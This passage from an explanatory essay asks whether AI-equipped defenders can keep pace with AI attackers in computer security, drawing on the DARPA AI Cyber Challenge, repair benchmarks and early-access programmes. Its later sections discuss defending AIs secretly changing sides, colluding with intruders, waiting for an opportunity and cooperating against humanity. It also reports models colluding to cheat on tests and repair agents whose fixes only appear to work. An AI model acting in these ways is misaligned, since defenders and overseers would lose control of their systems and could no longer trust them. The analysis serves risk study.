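The no-match premise is that the people defending a plan lack help comparable to the attacker's AI. Most of the argument so far has pitted a fast AI against people working at human speed. Critics call this comparison unfair because whoever can build an AI that finds flaws in minutes can presumably build one that repairs them in minutes, watches for intruders continuously and shuts them out without waiting for people to decide.

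### Superpowers on both sides

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this objection in *My response to AI 2027*, which discusses a well-known scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario, the leading AI kills almost everybody with biological weapons in mid-2030. By then, technology has cured cancer and ageing, and machines are covering the prairies with factories, yet people are about as easy to infect as they are today. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can build all that, the second-strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

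He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of four, instant warnings of infection by three, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles. The defences could deter an attack without being able to save everyone, because an AI that already held a powerful position might decide against an attack that would probably only half succeed.

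Buterin admits that he is also more optimistic about computer security than most specialists. An attacker who alone had a superhuman flaw-finder would find plenty to use, but developers who had one too could find the flaws before releasing the software. He expects flaws to survive in programs nobody bothers to secure and where the hard part is working out what people want, but not in the systems that keep people alive. His evidence for the trend is thin because it comes from an AI-generated survey of error rates. His better argument is that if 100 million superintelligent copies cannot produce secure code, superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes.

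In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from experience that defenders with powerful AI can search their own systems for flaws and repair them before an attacker finds them. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that automatic testing tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anybody could download these tools, but they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems.

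This precedent is encouraging, but the older tools mostly found flaws and left the rest of the attack to a person. AI agents can now do much of that too. The speed premise is about periods of painful change, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that computer security has been through them before, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines for a while.

They also warn that training models to refuse security work would deprive defenders of AI help, while determined attackers would train their own models. Hugging Face encountered this problem when commercial models refused to help investigate a break-in at the company.

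### Seven machines and 63 planted flaws

The best-known test of automatic defence is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, systems from seven teams worked without human help to search 54 million lines of real software for flaws the organisers had planted. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent). CyberScoop and others reported 77 and 61 per cent, because the organisers had at first counted 70 planted flaws. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems found 37 per cent and repaired 25 per cent.

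Each task cost about $152. Repairs took 45 minutes on average, which is fast enough to compete with the attacker in the PaperCut case, who needed almost four hours to make the first break-in.

The totals combine the work of all seven systems, so they overstate what any one system did. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, found that the ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crippled two of the leading entries. Another team lost most of its points for repairs because of an error in its own submission software. The planted flaws were also not especially difficult to find, since ordinary automatic testing in the laboratory found 34 of the 63.

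The systems did worse at repairing real flaws, which the organisers had not planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these, and the systems repaired 11, all in programs written in Java. They repaired none of the six they found in C, an older language used for much critical software. A later count by Zhang and colleagues is 25 real flaws found and 12 repaired, or about half, compared with 80 per cent of the planted flaws the systems found.

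### Repairs that only look finished

Some repairs passed every automatic test and were still wrong. Experts read the apparently successful repairs made by two AI agents that were not in the contest. They rejected 38 per cent of those by Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and 46 per cent of those by MultiRetrieval, a minimal repair agent taken from the winning team's system. The more accurate contest systems got 16 to 21 per cent wrong. One faulty repair stopped an image program from crashing but made the edges of the pictures the wrong colour.

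Those agents used models from 2025. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer combinations of agent and model on 213 repair tasks. It checked whether each repair stopped the original crash, whether it stopped related crashes, and whether the program still worked as intended.

| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Stopped related crashes too | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
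| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 82% | 59% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 81% | 58% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 76% | 57% |
| Average of all 11 | 83% | 66% | 45% |

The agents' most common mistake was to add a check where the program crashed, although the cause lay elsewhere. An attacker could then reach the same flaw by another route. Some agents removed the whole feature that contained the flaw. Tripling the spending limit raised the best agent's rate only from 59.2 to 61.5 per cent, and raising the limit again brought no further improvement. There were 67 tasks that no agent completed.

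Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause was in a different place from the crash, so agents would probably do better on a typical sample of flaws. Even so, their results are a reason not to count a flaw as fixed just because the original attack no longer works.

AI can help check repairs as well as write them. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) describes a repair that passed the usual tests even though it made the program reject every valid input. The paper's tool compares how a program behaves on harmless inputs before and after a repair. It caught 64 per cent of the repairs that changed a program's normal behaviour, whereas existing tests caught 6 per cent. But it also flags changes that developers made on purpose, so someone still has to review the results.

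### Why equal tools can give unequal results

Suppose a program has five serious flaws, and both sides have an AI that succeeds 59 per cent of the time, whether it is exploiting a flaw or repairing one. The attacker needs only one working exploit and has about a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.41⁵), while the defender needs all five repairs to be right and has about a 7 per cent chance of managing that at the first attempt (0.59⁵). The defender can check the repairs and try again, but the attacker may strike in the meantime.

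Defenders also have more to lose from a mistake. An attacker whose exploit fails usually loses a few minutes, while a failed repair can stop a hospital's computers. Defenders therefore have to test a repair before releasing it, but they cannot test it on every customer's mix of old and new equipment.

After defenders write a fix, they have to get it to every user. When the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, people who ran web servers could update them quickly. But Murphy and Stone note that the same software was inside industrial controls and network equipment, whose owners had to wait weeks for the manufacturers to rebuild and test their products. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, and their customers never received a fix.

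Writing fixes faster would not have helped those customers much. Google's flaw-hunting team says that, of the zero-days it reported, software makers fixed 96.9 per cent before its deadline for publication, normally 90 days. Many attacks succeed long after that, against organisations that have not installed the fix.

Defenders have some advantages because they choose the system and can slow down anyone inside it. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that these advantages could let defenders gain more from AI than attackers do if the AI is reliable and defenders keep up with new discoveries, but calls that outcome "far from guaranteed".

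### Organisations that adopt late

Murphy and Stone think the debate about who gains more from AI is largely irrelevant to most organisations. They focus on what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, employ few security staff and install updates slowly. In a British government survey, only 40 per cent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Only 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

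Many such organisations have escaped serious attack because skilled attackers are scarce. People with those skills can get comfortable legal jobs at software companies, and the police catch some of those who choose crime. If attacking a small firm takes $5,000 of a criminal's time and the expected gain is $1,000, the attack isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the cost to $200, it becomes worthwhile, although the firm is no richer and its defences are no worse. AI also lets less skilled people attack and makes it harder to trace who did it. Murphy and Stone predicted this in 2025, and in November 2026 the NCSC reported cheaper and more numerous attacks, as their prediction would suggest.

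An attack can do far more damage than the attacker gains. WannaCry, a program that locked computers' files for ransom, spread in 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for two months earlier. It caused more than $4 billion in losses but brought in only about $250,000.

Better tools do not help an organisation that won't use them. Equifax's own audit, years before its break-in, found eight problems with how the company installed patches. The audit recommended automatic patching and a complete list of the company's computers, but Equifax had finished neither when hackers broke in. Either an AI or an ordinary inventory program keeping such a list would probably have found the forgotten system the hackers used.

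Organisations that wait until after an attack to improve their defences may find it hard to catch up. If many suffer attacks at once, they will compete for the same few specialists, and rebuilding old systems can take years. They may also have too little reason to start early, because customers bear much of the harm when a company loses their data.

Murphy and Stone's advice to organisations is mostly about management. They recommend giving one senior person the authority to order security changes, keeping a list of everything the organisation runs, measuring how long a patch takes to reach every machine, and checking a supplier's security record before signing a contract. They add that organisations that write their own software can have AI review it, starting with whatever is exposed to the internet.

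In their view, governments should set a legal minimum standard and let people sue companies that fall short of it and lose their data. Governments should also subsidise security audits for small firms and pay for defensive technology that suppliers can apply on their customers' behalf. That last measure may do the most good, since it doesn't depend on thousands of reluctant organisations changing their habits.

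### A head start for defenders

AI developers can also give defenders a new model before anyone else gets it. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the hard part had become verifying, reporting and repairing them. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* treats the 10,000 as candidates, of which reviewers had confirmed 1,726 and developers had repaired only 97.

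Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the low number of repairs (97) "weird" and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic's counting method may partly explain the low number. By then Mozilla alone had repaired 271 flaws that it found with the same model, so the 97 must exclude repairs that at least some partners made to their own products.

Later figures are not much better. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck found 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public record, spread over 113 projects. Reports that Anthropic had withdrawn or that duplicated others outnumbered the repaired flaws. The developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports, one of which described a real security flaw. False reports take up time that maintainers could spend on repairs.

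The head start may also be short. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the most advanced AI. Some attackers don't need to wait for it to catch up, since the PaperCut attacker managed with a DeepSeek model. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects malicious actors to have frontier models soon.

To see what defenders might achieve in a few months, suppose they need one month to find a program's flaws and another to write and test the repairs. After that, half of the remaining users install the update each month. The table shows the share of users still exposed when attackers get an equally good AI.

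| Defenders' lead | At these speeds | If finding and repair take half as long | If users install twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 months | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| 6 months | 6% | 3% | 0.4% |

A two-month lead protects nobody unless defenders find and repair flaws faster, because otherwise the repairs are not ready until the lead is over. With a lead of four months or more, installing repairs faster helps more than finding and repairing flaws faster. These figures are optimistic because they assume that defenders find every flaw and repair it correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor call early access important but insufficient for similar reasons, and want AI-assisted testing to reach schools, hospitals and power grids.

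Several specialists expect attackers to benefit first and defenders later. In ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026), a report co-author wants policy to shorten the wait before defenders benefit. Eric Rescorla, who in 2005 doubted the value of searching for flaws, writes in a 2026 draft on AI security policy that attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time.

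A developer trying to contain its own newest model in a test environment gets no head start. That model is the most capable AI available, so any AI helping the defenders is either a weaker model or another copy of it.

### When the defending AI changes sides

If the contained AI is working against people, its copies may be too. The objection that defenders will have AI assumes that their AI is on their side. Buterin accepts this point, and his first precondition for a successful defence is that local security forces are not all "puppets" of the leading AI. He thinks this precondition may or may not be met, since governments might develop their own systems or might all buy from one supplier.

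Many defences could depend on the same few AI suppliers. In the DARPA contest, seven rival teams each built their own defence, but about 94 per cent of their spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. If one company's models had a hidden hostile aim, several of these defences could fail together. The tests that missed accidental flaws in repairs would also miss many deliberate ones. Running a model on one's own computers only partly addresses this risk because, as Rescorla notes, a model trained by an untrusted party may still behave maliciously.

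In Cold Takes, Karnofsky thinks AI could still bring down civilisation even if many companies and governments had their own. He finds it reasonable to expect them to balance one another against many other dangers. But if the AIs on every side had aims different from people's and were willing to work together, the outcome would depend on the strength of all the AIs compared with that of all the people. The AIs would mostly behave well while they waited for an opportunity, as would-be rebels avoid isolated uprisings that are sure to fail. Meanwhile, AIs assigned to help a security team could cooperate with the intruders.

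Each AI that changes sides counts twice, because the defenders lose it and the attackers gain it. Suppose the attackers have 20 units of strength and the defenders have 80, of which 70 come from AI. If AIs worth 30 units switch, each side has 50. People who rely heavily on AI for defence could therefore lose their advantage even if most of their AIs stayed loyal.

Yudkowsky's version, in his 2022 list of arguments, does not require the AIs to share a goal. He expects superintelligences to make bargains by reasoning about one another's code, which would let each predict whether the others would keep their promises. People could not take part, because they can't read the code well enough to give or check such assurances. He concludes that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

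The reward for excluding humanity depends on how much people control. If humanity and the 20 AIs each had an equal share of the world's resources, excluding humanity would raise each AI's share only from 4.8 to 5 per cent. If humanity had half, excluding it would double each AI's share. The mechanism also seems to need superintelligence, because human specialists cannot reliably work out a large model's intentions from its code. An AI of similar ability presumably could not either, and would have to rely on trust or threats as people do.

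Critics object that this argument assumes the AIs would coordinate without showing that they would. Karnofsky says openly that he is assuming it. Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky's list, argued that developers need not rely on what AIs would choose to do, because training can select for AIs that compete, for example by finding flaws in each other's proposals.

A conspiracy also has to stay secret. If each of 20 AIs independently had a 5 per cent chance of revealing the plan, the chance that none did would be about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). With 100 AIs it would be under 1 per cent. But copies of one model are not independent, and might all keep quiet for the same reason. A defence that uses models from several makers is therefore harder to subvert, unless the makers trained them in much the same way.

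There is now some evidence of AI models coordinating on a small scale. OpenAI's models colluded to cheat on tests, but they came from one company and were pursuing a task it had set them. In the vending-machine contest, models from competing companies made a deal, but it soon broke down.
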